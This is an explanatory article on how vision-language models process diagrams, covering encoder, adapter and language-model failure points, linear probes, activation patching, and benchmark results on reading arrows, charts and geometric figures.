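# Where vision-language models work out answers about diagrams: the vision encoder or the language model

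## How an image becomes an answer, and the three places where it can go wrong

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models to describe photographs, read forms and answer questions about charts and diagrams. Most of them have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers). A small network, the adapter, converts these vectors into a form the language model can take as input. The language model, the kind of network behind text chatbots, then writes the answer.

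Vision-language models have uneven skill with diagrams. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that names the colour of a node almost without error but does little better than chance on the direction of an arrow. The fault could lie in the encoder, the adapter or the language model, and the wrong answer looks the same in each case. Researchers tell these cases apart by recording and altering the numbers inside a model while it runs. This requires full access to the model, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models of roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether the evidence carries over to the largest commercial systems.

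### From patches to a written answer

Take a drawing of five lettered circles joined by arrows, and the question "Does an arrow run from A to B?"

The encoder first cuts the drawing into patches, small squares of equal size, and turns each patch into one vector. In the encoders of Google's Gemma 4 models, each patch is 16 pixels on a side, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Circle A might cover a few patches, the line towards B ten more, and the arrowhead one or two. No single patch contains the answer, so some part of the model has to find A, B and the line between them, and work out which end has the arrowhead.

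Combining information across patches is the work of the encoder's layers, of which there are typically a few dozen. Each layer performs two operations. Attention gives every position a weighted sum of information from other positions, with larger weights where the vectors match better by a learned measure. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position on its own. The layer adds both results to the vector it received. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this for the language model, and standard vision encoders follow the same scheme:

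h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state (the vector at position i after layer l), a is the output of attention, and f is the output of the feed-forward network. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information about A or B in the patch with the arrowhead must have come through attention.

After the last encoder layer the vectors pass through the adapter, often a network of just two layers. It changes the length of each vector and, in many models, also the number of vectors. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, give the sizes for three open models:

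| Model | Vectors from the encoder | Vectors after the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576, each of 1,024 numbers | 576, each of 4,096 numbers |
| Idefics2 | 576, each of 1,152 numbers | 64, each of 4,096 numbers |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576, each of 1,280 numbers | 144, each of 3,584 numbers |

Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector, so an arrowhead and the rim of the circle it touches may share a vector. Idefics2 compresses the image further, to a ninth as many vectors as patches.

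The model now places the converted vectors, the image tokens, in a row with the text tokens, which stand for the pieces of the question. With E for the encoder, C for the adapter, T for the table that turns text into vectors and LM for the language model, the whole computation on an image x and a question q is

answer = LM( [ C(E(x)), T(q) ] )

The language model's layers repeat the same cycle of attention and feed-forward steps, but each position can draw only on positions before it. In most current models the image comes before the question, so information flows from the image tokens to the question and from both to the answer, as *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) describes. Information can't flow from the question back to the image. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hidden states at image positions therefore hold only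 what the image provides, in every layer of the language model.

Neither the encoder nor the image tokens inside the language model have access to the question. If a hidden state near the arrow encodes "from A to B", the model has worked that out without knowing that the question would be about A and B, and it presumably does the same for the other arrows in the drawing. Otherwise, the text positions must collect the pieces (two letters, a line, an arrowhead) and combine them in the remaining layers. A model could also do some of each.

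To produce the answer, the language model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position in the sequence by a matrix with one row for every entry in its vocabulary, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, "Yes" or "No" has the highest probability, and the model writes it.

### Three ways of joining the parts

The most common design places image tokens in the language model's input, as described above. *NeoMME* (2026) lists LLaVA, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL among the models that use it. The language model then processes image tokens much like words, and its layers keep transforming them. A researcher can follow one patch, or at least the merged vector that contains it, from the first encoder layer to the last layer of the language model.

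Cross-attention keeps the image vectors out of the language model's input sequence. In Flamingo, the model that made this design well known, extra attention layers inside the language model let the text positions draw directly on the encoder's vectors. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes how the image vectors serve as keys, which attention matches against, and values, which it copies from. Meta's Llama 3.2 also works this way. The language model's own layers do not change the image vectors, so any visual processing the encoder has not done must happen at text positions.

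The third design, DeepStack, adds visual information at several points in the language model. In the original version, from *DeepStack* (2024), a coarse view of the image enters at the input as usual. The model also encodes an enlarged copy, splits the result into several sets of vectors, and adds one set to the image positions after each of the first few language model layers. If X is the image tokens at the input, P is the first layer and S is the first extra set, the hidden states at the image positions become P(X) + S. The next layer takes that sum as its input, and the model adds the next set to its output. Adding more sets doesn't make the row of vectors longer.

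Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the main model studied by Yoshida and colleagues, uses a variant. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the extra sets come from three depths of the vision encoder. Each passes through its own adapter, and the model adds them to the hidden states of the first three language model layers.

This makes it harder to separate the encoder from the language model. *DeepStack* describes the early language model layers as working much like an encoder, since they keep refining image vectors as new visual detail arrives. Researchers usually read the hidden states layer by layer and credit the language model with whatever first appears there. But in Qwen3-VL, a signal that first appears after the second language model layer may have come straight from the middle of the encoder. Erasing the image tokens at the input also doesn't remove all the visual information, because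 visual features are added three more times after that.

We can't tell from the design how much those deliveries matter. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) sent one version of a photograph to the input and another to the later layers, with only the colour of a single object changed. The original DeepStack model's answers tended to match the version sent to the later layers, while Qwen3-VL's tended to match the version sent to the input.

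A few recent models drop the encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses a front end adapted from the 12-billion-parameter "Unified" version of Gemma 4. It passes raw pixels through a few normalising and linear steps, then into the language model. All combining of patches then happens in the language model, which shows that such a network can learn to do it, though not yet as well as a model with an encoder. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), versions without an encoder trail those with one on visual questions, and the basic version falls furthest behind on charts and on reading text in images.

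### Three failures behind one wrong answer

Suppose the arrow runs from A to B and the model answers "No". *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of such an error.

The encoder may fail to capture the arrow's direction. Its vectors might represent a line between two circles but not which end has the arrowhead. No adapter or language model could then recover the answer, except by guessing from what diagrams usually look like. The fix would be a better encoder or a sharper image.

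Alternatively, the encoder's vectors may contain the direction, but the adapter may not pass it on in a usable form. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The adapter may discard information, as it could when reducing 576 vectors to 64. Or it may keep the information but distort it, so that vectors for different situations, such as an arrow pointing left and one pointing right, become hard to tell apart. A new or larger adapter on the same encoder should help in both cases. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) tested this on models that had lost the ability to locate objects, and adding a third adapter layer restored it in some of them.

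Finally, the language model may receive the direction intact but fail to use it. Attention at the text positions may draw on the wrong patches, or the right information may reach the last position but be outweighed by a habit learned from text. The remedy is to change how the language model finds and uses the information it already has, since a better encoder would not help.

The three accounts make different predictions about where a direct reading of the hidden states should succeed:

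| What went wrong | Direction readable in the encoder's output | Direction readable in the image tokens | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | no | no | a better encoder |
| Discarded in the handover | yes | no | a better adapter |
| Distorted in the handover | yes | perhaps | a better adapter |
| Arrived but not used | yes | yes | further training of the language model |

The third row causes most of the difficulty. If a researcher trains a new reading tool on the image tokens, the tool may learn to undo the distortion, and the researcher will then report that the information arrived. The language model has not been trained to do this, so to the researcher, a distorted signal can look exactly like one that the model received intact but didn't use.

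Evidence from the encoder alone is even less conclusive. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines images that researchers had altered without changing the models' answers. In most cases the encoders' output reflected the alteration, which is evidence against the first failure on those images. This result can't distinguish between the other two failures, because the study didn't examine the adapter's output. The study also tested only whether the encoders' output showed that the image had changed, which is less specific than the fact the question asked about.

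These failures can occur together. For example, the encoder may represent direction only weakly, the adapter may weaken that signal further, and the language model may then make little use of it.

### Reading, erasing and swapping

The standard reading tool is the linear probe, a one-layer classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. For a hidden state h it computes

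y = argmax (W h + b)

W is a matrix with one row per possible label, b is a list of constants, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. To test for the arrow's direction, a researcher might draw 200 diagrams, half with the arrow from A to B and half with it reversed, record the hidden state at one patch after one layer, train W and b on most of the diagrams, and test them on the rest. If the probe gets 90% right where guessing gives 50%, direction is linearly decodable at that patch and layer. An accuracy of 55% would usually count too, given enough test diagrams, but a signal that weak could not support reliable answers.

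A probe can score well by using a shortcut. When Yoshida and colleagues trained one to report the colour of node A, it reached 100% accuracy on some patches by reporting whatever colour the patch contained, without detecting whether the node was A. They eliminated the shortcut by adding diagrams with no node A and an extra label, "absent", so that the probe had to detect whether A was present as well as its colour.

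Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Tartaglini and colleagues note that a probe may rely on features that the model doesn't use or uses for something unrelated. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because the information may be spread over several positions or encoded nonlinearly, meaning that only a more complex function than a linear probe can recover it.

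Veikherman and colleagues try to quantify this uncertainty by estimating the share of a model's errors in which the evidence was present. They rerun the probe on two altered copies of each image, one with the relevant object highlighted and one with it obscured. To take invented figures, if the probe finds the evidence in 70 of 100 errors on the original images, finds it in 90 after highlighting, and misses it in 80 after obscuring, the true share lies between 1 − 0.30/0.80, or about 63%, and 0.70/0.90, or about 78%. The calculation assumes that the probe is no more successful on highlighted images than on ordinary images that contain the evidence. A bright box around an object could well make the probe more successful, in which case the upper limit would be too low.

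To test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states. An erasing intervention replaces chosen hidden states with an uninformative average, taken over many images and positions, then lets the model continue. For example, if node A covers six patches, erasing them might cut accuracy on questions about its colour from 95% to 40%. This drop alone proves little, because any damage can disrupt a network. Yoshida and colleagues therefore also erase the same number of patches at random positions and subtract the resulting drop. If random erasure lowers accuracy only to 93%, the remaining 53 points of the drop are specific to node A's positions.

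An intervention shows that the model uses a signal only if the damage is specific to that signal, and a control that erases random patches only partly establishes this. Most of a diagram is blank, so random patches are often empty. Erasing a patch also removes everything stored there, including colour, shape, letter and any trace of an arrow. The drop in performance proves that the model needed something at those positions, but identifying the signal requires a further comparison, such as showing that the erasure severely disrupts answers about colour but not answers about the number of arrows.

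A swapping intervention, also called activation patching or interchange intervention, allows a more specific prediction. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies selected hidden states from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run's answer changes to the second's. For example, two drawings might differ only in the direction of one arrow, so that the model answers "Yes" for the first and "No" for the second. If the copied states encode the arrow's direction and the model uses that information, the first answer should change to "No".

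A well-chosen pair of inputs can also show what information the hidden states carry. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The first image has three coloured squares, and the question is about the leftmost, which is red. The second image has other colours, and the question is about the rightmost square, which is black. The researchers copy the hidden state at the last position in one layer from the second run into the first. If the answer stays red, the copied state had no effect at that layer. If it becomes black, the state carried the colour itself. If it becomes blue, the colour of the rightmost square in the *first* image, the state carried the square's place in the order, and the model looked up the colour afterwards.

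Swaps need controls too. Du and colleagues ask the altered model a second question, about an object they left alone, and subtract any shift in that answer from the shift in the first answer. The layer at which the swap is made also matters. Copying all the patches before the first encoder layer amounts to showing the model the other image, so success there doesn't show how the model works.

Both interventions are least informative when the model already fails. Erasure cannot push accuracy much below chance, and a swap can transfer a correct answer only if the model had one, which is why Cui and colleagues run their swaps on examples the model gets right. Several open models answer questions about the direction of arrows at about chance, so most of the evidence on arrows has to come from the probe.

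## Correct answers that do not come from reading the diagram

A model can answer a question about a diagram correctly without reading the relevant part. If a drawing shows krill and a fish, the model may have learned from its training text that fish eat krill, so it can answer without reading the arrow between them. Researchers have to rule this out before they can find where a model reads arrows.

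### Labels are easy, arrows are hard

Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, tested nine 2024-generation models on two sets of diagrams. They generated one set by placing two to nine everyday things, such as a cow, on a page as words or pictures and joining them at random with arrows. The other set has 1,001 real diagrams from subjects such as ecology, astronomy and geology. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

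Some questions are about entities, such as which of these things is in the diagram or how many things there are. Others are about relations, such as which of these pairs is connected or how many things are connected to the cow. For the real diagrams, Hou and colleagues also separated questions that draw on background knowledge ("Which is not the predator of Krill?") from questions that don't ("Which entity is connected to Fish?").

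| Question | Average of nine models | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated diagrams: recognise a text label | 87.5% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Generated diagrams: count text labels | 81.8% | 73.0% | 100.0% |
| Generated diagrams: recognise a connection | 58.9% | 59.8% | 76.6% |
| Generated diagrams: count connections | 52.6% | 51.5% | 70.2% |
| Real diagrams: recognise a relation, no knowledge needed | 60.0% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
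| Real diagrams: recognise a relation, knowledge needed | 68.7% | 71.4% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o was almost perfect on labels but missed about a quarter of the connections. Even the connection score may overstate how well it read the diagrams, because a model can tell that two things are connected without knowing which end of the line has the arrowhead.

Most models did better on the questions in the last row, even though these should be the hardest. They use real diagrams, which are more crowded and varied than the generated ones, and they also require outside knowledge. Hou and colleagues suspected that the models were recognising the labels and then recalling how the labelled things are usually related.

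To test this, they generated new diagrams in which arrows joined only things with related names, as measured by the similarity of their word vectors. Average accuracy at recognising connections rose from 58.9% to 70.9%, while accuracy at counting them barely changed (52.6% to 53.3%). A shortcut would produce this pattern, because knowing which things go together helps a model pick out a connected pair but doesn't help it count the arrows. If the new diagrams had just been easier to read, counting should have improved too.

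The comparison within the real diagrams is weaker evidence, because the two kinds of question differ in more than their need for knowledge. The models also seem to have made some use of the arrows, since their accuracy on relations fell as the number of entities in a diagram grew. A model working purely from memory should do about as well on a crowded food web as on a sparse one. The models probably used both the diagram and memory, and relied more on memory where the drawing was hard to follow.

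### A food web without its arrows

Suppose a model is given a food web with krill, fish and squid and asked, "Which of these animals eats krill?" Arrows in a food web conventionally run from the eaten to the eater. To read the answer off the drawing, the model has to find the krill, follow a line away from it, check that the arrowhead is at the far end, and read the label there. It could also read only the labels and answer from memory. Both methods produce "fish", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

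Changing the arrows in a diagram can reveal whether a model is reading them. Hou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify a predator in a food web and count the food chains. They asked again after deleting all the arrows, and a third time after adding random arrows that made the original answers wrong. GPT-4o gave the same answers all three times. The test used only one diagram and two questions, so it shows that a model can answer without reading the arrows but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

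The shortcut affects every method of finding where a model works out its answer. A correct answer about the krill is not evidence that the encoder represented the arrows, because the model may have answered without using them. If a researcher erases the patches that contain the arrow and the model still answers "fish", the researcher might conclude that the model stores the arrow's direction somewhere else, perhaps in the patches around the two animals, when the model never used the direction at all. A linear probe trained only on food webs with an arrow from krill to fish could likewise predict that arrow wherever it detects the two labels.

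It is just as hard to tell which component caused a wrong answer. GPT-4o may have named the old predator in the scrambled food web because its encoder failed to capture the new arrows, or because its language model answered from memory instead of using them.

For this reason, later experiments use diagrams with no real-world content. In the main experiments of Yoshida and colleagues, each diagram has five nodes identified by letters, so a model can't have learned from its training text that A points to D. The positions of the nodes need to be uninformative too. Flowcharts mostly run down the page, so a model could guess an arrow's direction from which box is higher. The rules that flowcharts follow can also give answers away. As Yoshida and colleagues note, every box in their flowcharts except the start and the end has at least one arrow coming in and one going out, so a model could answer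 "Does any arrow leave this box?" without looking at the diagram.

Lettered graphs are unlike most diagrams people use, so a model may read them less well than it reads familiar diagrams. Yoshida and colleagues therefore repeated most of their tests on flowcharts with text labels and conventional layouts.

### Separating perception from reasoning

Most tests of mathematical diagrams require a model to read the figure and then calculate or prove something, so a wrong answer could come from either step. In *Math Blind* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues use only questions that a person could answer at a glance: what shape this is, how many circles there are, whether two lines are parallel, where the triangle is. Their test, which they first published as *MATHGLANCE* (2025), has 1,609 questions on 1,198 images of plane figures, solids and charts.

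For the "where" questions, the model must give the coordinates of a box around the shape. The answer counts as correct if the area shared by this box and the true box is at least 65% of the area the two cover together. These are the scores on plane geometry, including one for a 32-billion-parameter model from the *Math Blind* project page:

| Model | Name the shape | Count | Identify a relation | Locate |
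|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.2% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 53.2% | 62.5% | 1.1% |
| SVE-Math-DeepSeek-7B | 52.4% | 36.0% | 51.0% | 3.6% |
| The same model after training on geometry | 75.8% | 88.4% | 97.5% | 82.9% |

Entities are no easier than relations here, which qualifies the result from Hou and colleagues. Their entities came with a word or a recognisable picture. A scalene triangle has neither, and telling it from an isosceles one requires comparing side lengths. In 2024 and 2025, models recognised labels and familiar objects well, but not geometric forms.

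The near-zero scores for locating shapes may understate how well the models perceive positions, because a mismatch in how they write coordinates could explain part of the failure. It would be strange if a 32-billion-parameter model perceived positions so much worse than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The last two rows of the table help show where the failure occurs. Sun and colleagues took SVE-Math-DeepSeek, a model specialised for mathematics, and trained its adapter and language model, but not its vision encoder, on 200,000 examples that explicitly describe the shapes, positions and relations in geometric figures. Accuracy at locating shapes rose from 3.6% to 82.9%, so the encoder's output must already have contained the positions, and the original failure came later in the model. However, the new training examples closely resembled the test, and this encoder had been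 specially trained to detect geometric shapes, so an ordinary encoder's output might contain less of this information.

Better perception improved reasoning only slightly. The trained model gained 49 points on plane geometry overall, but 2.6 to 3.8 points on three tests of mathematical reasoning. This may be because models can answer many questions in those tests without seeing the figure clearly.

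Sun and colleagues found that models take a related shortcut by relying on the wording of the prompt. They added a false statement to the questions about relations, for example that two parallel lines are perpendicular. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 38.0% for GPT-4o, from 52.0% to 30.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 60.0% to 18.0% for InternVL2.5-8B. Adding true but irrelevant details had much less effect on most models, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drop. Sun and colleagues call this "blind faith in text" and attribute it to weak perception. The results fit that explanation only loosely, because InternVL2.5-8B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B before the false statement was added, yet its accuracy fell further. A model that correctly detects the parallel lines might still answer according to the false statement.

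Newer models can also answer correctly without reading the diagram. *MathSight* (2026) tests models on university-level mathematics problems with and without their figures. Without images, Qwen3-VL scored higher than it did with them, and higher than GPT-5. The text of these problems evidently contained most of what the model needed.

### What frontier models can read in late 2026

The scores from 2024 are no longer a guide to the best models. *FlowExtract* (2026) recounts an evaluation on 13,858 flowcharts in which models such as GPT-4V and Claude 3 read the boxes reasonably well but scored below 0.30 on the connections. The measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported connections that are in the diagram) with recall R (the share of the diagram's connections that the model reports):

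F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model can't score well on this measure by answering a few convenient questions, because it has to list every connection and is penalised for inventing any. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, used it in October 2026 on 1,200 generated diagrams of six kinds, including food webs, circuits and workflows. F1 is given here as a percentage:

| Model | Nodes | Connections | Connections in food webs |
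|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.8 | 81.1 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4 | 70.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.2 | 46.1 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on such diagrams | 97.8 | 91.6 | 87.2 |

Even small open models can read nodes almost perfectly, but they still read connections less well than large models do. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4 on the simplest diagrams and 76.8 on the most difficult, which have more nodes and more crossing lines.

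GPT-5.6 did worst on food webs, the subject where GPT-4o got its answers from background knowledge. The density of these food webs may be enough to explain this. But background knowledge also helps less in this task, because knowing that fish eat krill doesn't tell a model whether a particular drawing has an arrow between them. A model that filled in plausible arrows from memory would lose precision.

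Working out the direction of connections no longer seems to be a special difficulty for frontier models, though it still is for several small open models. Guo and colleagues compared route maps with one-way connections to maps where every connection runs both ways, which leaves no direction to work out. GPT-5.6 scored 86.7 on both.

The last row of the table shows that these models can improve without getting larger. Training on 18,000 similar diagrams raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 46.1 to 80.0, and having it list the nodes first and then the connections from a few nodes at a time raised the score to 91.6. Much of this improvement was specific to the generated drawings, though. On real network diagrams from another collection, the same training raised the score only from 49.8 to 53.2, while GPT-5.6 scored 68.7 with no special training.

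Models have made similar progress on charts. In 2025, they did much worse than people on *ChartMuseum*, a set of 1,162 expert-written questions about real charts. According to Surge AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models, several models now exceed 80% on it, and frontier models score around 90% on CharXiv, another established test. Surge AI responded with Chartography, a test in which professionals ask about the specialised charts they use at work, such as survival curves and wind roses. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score at launch, 45%. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%.

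The errors Surge AI catalogued at launch were mostly in fine perception. Models missed thin or overlapping lines, or followed the right curve but misread its height by a gridline or two. Their answers varied widely on three-dimensional plots. Longer reasoning often didn't correct the misreading. Newer models must have overcome some of these problems to score 71%, but they still get more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

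All this limits what we can infer about frontier models from the internal evidence. The open models whose internals researchers can study struggle with single arrows in five-node graphs, a task the best closed models can probably do. Both still struggle with dense connections and exact values, but not necessarily for the same reason.

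## Nodes and arrows: what linear probes find in each part of the model

Small open models can name the colour of a node but fail to tell which way an arrow in the same drawing points. To look for where in the model information about the arrow is lost, Yoshida and colleagues, a group at Tohoku University and the Japanese telecoms company NTT, trained linear probes on the hidden states of four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL 8B (their main subject), Qwen2.5-VL 7B, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. From the vision encoder, the probes could read the properties of single nodes but very little about the arrow between two named nodes. Information about the arrow became readable in the language model, at the words of the question that name the nodes.

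### Eleven properties of a five-node drawing

Each drawing has five nodes, marked with letters and joined by solid or dashed arrows. Nodes and arrows come in eight colours, and nodes come in five shapes. Triangles are left out because they look like arrowheads. The questions concern node A, the arrow between A and B, or the whole drawing. Since there are always five nodes, the node-counting question is how many are marked A.

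| Group | Property | Possible answers | Guessing | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | Colour of A | 8 colours | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| One node | Shape of A | 5 shapes | 20% | 78.4% |
| One node | Arrows into A | 0 to 4 | 20% | 53.7% |
| One node | Arrows out of A | 0 to 4 | 20% | 40.6% |
| Two nodes | Colour of the arrow between A and B | 8 colours | 12.5% | 80.6% |
| Two nodes | Style of that arrow | solid, dashed | 50% | 85.7% |
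| Two nodes | Whether there is an arrow | exist, not exist | 50% | 81.2% |
| Two nodes | Direction of the arrow | forward, backward | 50% | 53.9% |
| Two nodes | Path from A to B through any number of arrows | exist, not exist | 50% | 55.9% |
| Whole drawing | Nodes labelled A | 1 to 5 | 20% | 78.7% |
| Whole drawing | Number of arrows | 1 to 5 | 20% | 83.8% |

Qwen3-VL usually gets right whether an arrow joins A and B, what colour it is and whether it is dashed, so it must be finding the right line. It fails when it has to tell the two ends of the line apart. Following a path requires doing this for each arrow. Counting the arrows into A also depends on direction, but a model can score above 20% on that question by counting the lines that touch A.

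Under the scoring rule, a reply is correct if it contains the right answer as a string of characters. Taken literally, the rule would accept "not exist" where the right answer is "exist", so the scores for existence and paths may be too high. This problem doesn't affect the direction scores. The other three models also scored between 46.0% and 50.3% on direction in the first version of the study.

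### Training probes that can't take shortcuts

Each probe does the same task as the model, but from a single hidden state. In each layer, all image patches share one probe, whether a patch shows node A, another node or blank paper. Each text token in the question has its own probe in every layer. The training drawings place the nodes at random, with 100 drawings for each possible answer.

In pilot runs, the probes learned shortcuts for all eleven properties. They output the colour of a patch without detecting node A, or relied on the shape in the patch or the patch's position. The training drawings did not discourage this. Every drawing contained a node A, so a probe that output the colour of its patch was right whenever the patch lay inside A. For patches outside A, it had little other information to use.

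Yoshida and colleagues solved the problem by adding as many drawings labelled "absent" as there were ordinary drawings. Each "absent" drawing lacked the node or arrow in question. If a probe succeeds at a patch, it therefore means that the patch's hidden state combines the colour with the identity of the node.

They tested the probes on new drawings in which each letter keeps its place from image to image, which let them map accuracy patch by patch. They repeated this for several layouts and summarised each layer by its best patch:

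MaxAcc(l) = mean over layouts d of [ max over positions t of acc(l, t, d) ]

Here acc(l, t, d) is the accuracy of the probe for layer l at position t on layout d. The probe succeeds at a position if its accuracy exceeds 1/k, where k is the number of possible answers, excluding "absent". For direction, the threshold is 50%.

### Nodes in the encoder, but hardly any arrows

In Qwen3-VL's encoder, probe accuracy on the properties of node A rises with depth. The successful patches cluster around A, and when Yoshida and colleagues moved A from the bottom right of the drawing to the left, the cluster moved with it. They found the same pattern with larger nodes and in drawings with seven nodes, though in the seven-node drawings accuracy was slightly lower and fewer patches passed the threshold.

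The number of nodes with the letter A and the number of arrows also become readable in the encoder, but in a different place. In the later layers, linear probes can read both counts from almost every patch, even blank ones. Earlier work on vision encoders had found image-wide information in only about 2% of background patches.

Arrow properties stay near the threshold in every layer of the encoder. The March version of the study also gives the share of patches that passed the threshold in the other three models, which makes the contrast easier to see:

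| Property | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of A | 28.5% | 89.8% | 7.6% |
| Arrows into A | 37.9% | 94.4% | 7.1% |
| Colour of the arrow between A and B | 16.0% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Whether there is an arrow | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Direction of the arrow | 1.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Path from A to B | 28.1% | 65.3% | 11.0% |
| Number of arrows | 100% | 100% | 82.4% |

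LLaVA-1.5 has 576 patches, so its 0.2% for existence is a single patch. No patch passed for direction. In the same model, probes can read node A's colour from patches across nearly the whole image, and they are more accurate in the background than at the node itself. In Gemma 3, they can read the colour only in a small area.

The high figures for paths look odd, since following a path is harder than seeing one arrow. The probes may have been using the total number of arrows, which they can read from almost every patch. A drawing with more arrows is more likely to contain a path from A to B, unless the dataset compensates for this. Probes for the number of arrows into A could use the same shortcut, because a drawing with four arrows into A must have at least four arrows in total. Adding "absent" drawings doesn't remove this kind of shortcut.

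### How much luck the threshold lets through

Any excess over guessing counts as success under this threshold, and MaxAcc takes the best of several hundred patches. Some will exceed 50% by luck. The test for direction uses 200 drawings per layout. If a patch holds no information about direction and the probe never predicts "absent", its accuracy averages 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

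The best of 400 independent patches would typically score 60.5%, about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring patches hold similar information, so the 400 behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but even the best of 50 would reach about 58%. Averaging over layouts doesn't remove this excess, because each layout contributes the patch that happened to score highest.

The "absent" label pulls scores the other way. Every test drawing for direction contains the arrow, so each prediction of "absent" is a mistake. In training, half the drawings had the label "absent" and only a quarter had each direction. A probe with nothing to go on should therefore predict "absent" most of the time. Even a modest share of such predictions cancels the effect of luck:

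| Share of drawings the probe labels "absent" | Average patch without information | Best of 400 such patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 60.5% |
| 10% | 45% | 55.4% |
| 20% | 40% | 50.3% |
| 30% | 35% | 45.0% |

Fewer than 2% of patches exceeded 50% for direction in each of the three models, which suggests that "absent" was a common prediction. Without it, chance alone would have put nearly half of all patches above 50%.

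The threshold can therefore also fail a probe even when the hidden states contain the direction. For example, a probe that predicts "absent" for 60% of the drawings and gets the direction right for all the rest scores 40%, which counts as a failure, although the hidden states clearly contain the direction. A best-patch score near 50% is thus weak evidence about whether the encoder holds information about direction at individual patches. It might hold none, or it might hold some that is hard for the probe to link to A and B.

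Researchers who decode brain recordings have the same problem with small samples. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* gives the usual cut-offs for a single test. With 200 trials and two classes, accuracy has to exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level and 61% at the 0.001 level. Taking the best of many tests requires a stricter comparison. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* does this by shuffling the labels 1,000 times, recomputing the accuracies, and correcting for multiple testing using the maximum accuracy across all tests. The same procedure would work for patches. Scoring direction only on drawings where the probe doesn't predict "absent" would also help.

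Luck matters less when there are more possible answers. For the colour of node A, there are 800 test drawings per layout. If none of the 400 patches carried information about the colour, the best one would still reach about 16% accuracy, against 12.5% for guessing. Luck is therefore mainly a concern for the four properties with two possible answers, which all involve arrows or paths. It can't explain the node results, because it would not produce a cluster of successful patches that follows node A across the page.

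### The same weakness in CLIP

Other experiments support the finding that encoders represent arrows poorly. Most of them concern CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Many vision-language models, including LLaVA, use CLIP.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do Vision Models Encode Diagram Attributes?*, compared CLIP with BLIP, a similar model, on 33,750 drawings of three-node graphs. They averaged each layer's hidden states over all patches and applied partial least squares regression, a linear method that first compresses the data to a few dimensions chosen to track the label. In most layers of both models, the regression could easily distinguish the colours and shapes of nodes and the colours of arrows. It was worse at detecting whether an arrow existed and which way it pointed, especially in the models' final output.

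Linear probes detected arrows relatively well from CLIP's early layers, but their accuracy fell in later layers. The researchers suggest that CLIP either loses the information or moves it into a more complex form that is hard to extract. The early success may be partly due to the dataset, which has only ten arrangements of the three nodes, so the test drawings reuse arrangements from the training drawings. A probe could learn what an arrow looks like in each arrangement even if the encoder doesn't represent "from A to B" in a general way.

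Searching the drawings by caption gave a similar result. In *How Well Do Vision Models Encode Diagram Attributes?*, CLIP ranked the drawings by how well they matched captions such as "A directed graph with red nodes". Its mean average precision, which is high when correct drawings come near the top of the list, was 0.868 for node colour, compared with 0.234 for random ranking. For captions about arrows it was 0.313, slightly below the 0.362 for random ranking.

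A separate group at Hitachi then asked whether training could fix this. Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, generated 100,000 drawings of random graphs with up to eight lettered nodes and used 90% of them for training. Each caption listed the arrows in the form "A --> B". They trained CLIP to give matching drawings and captions similar vectors, and they probed it before and after. Guessing scores 50% on each task:

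| Encoder | Is the letter in the drawing? | Are the two nodes joined? | Which way does the arrow point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, as released | 95.9% | 63.9% | 51.8% |
| Smaller CLIP, after training | 99.4% | 72.6% | 85.7% |
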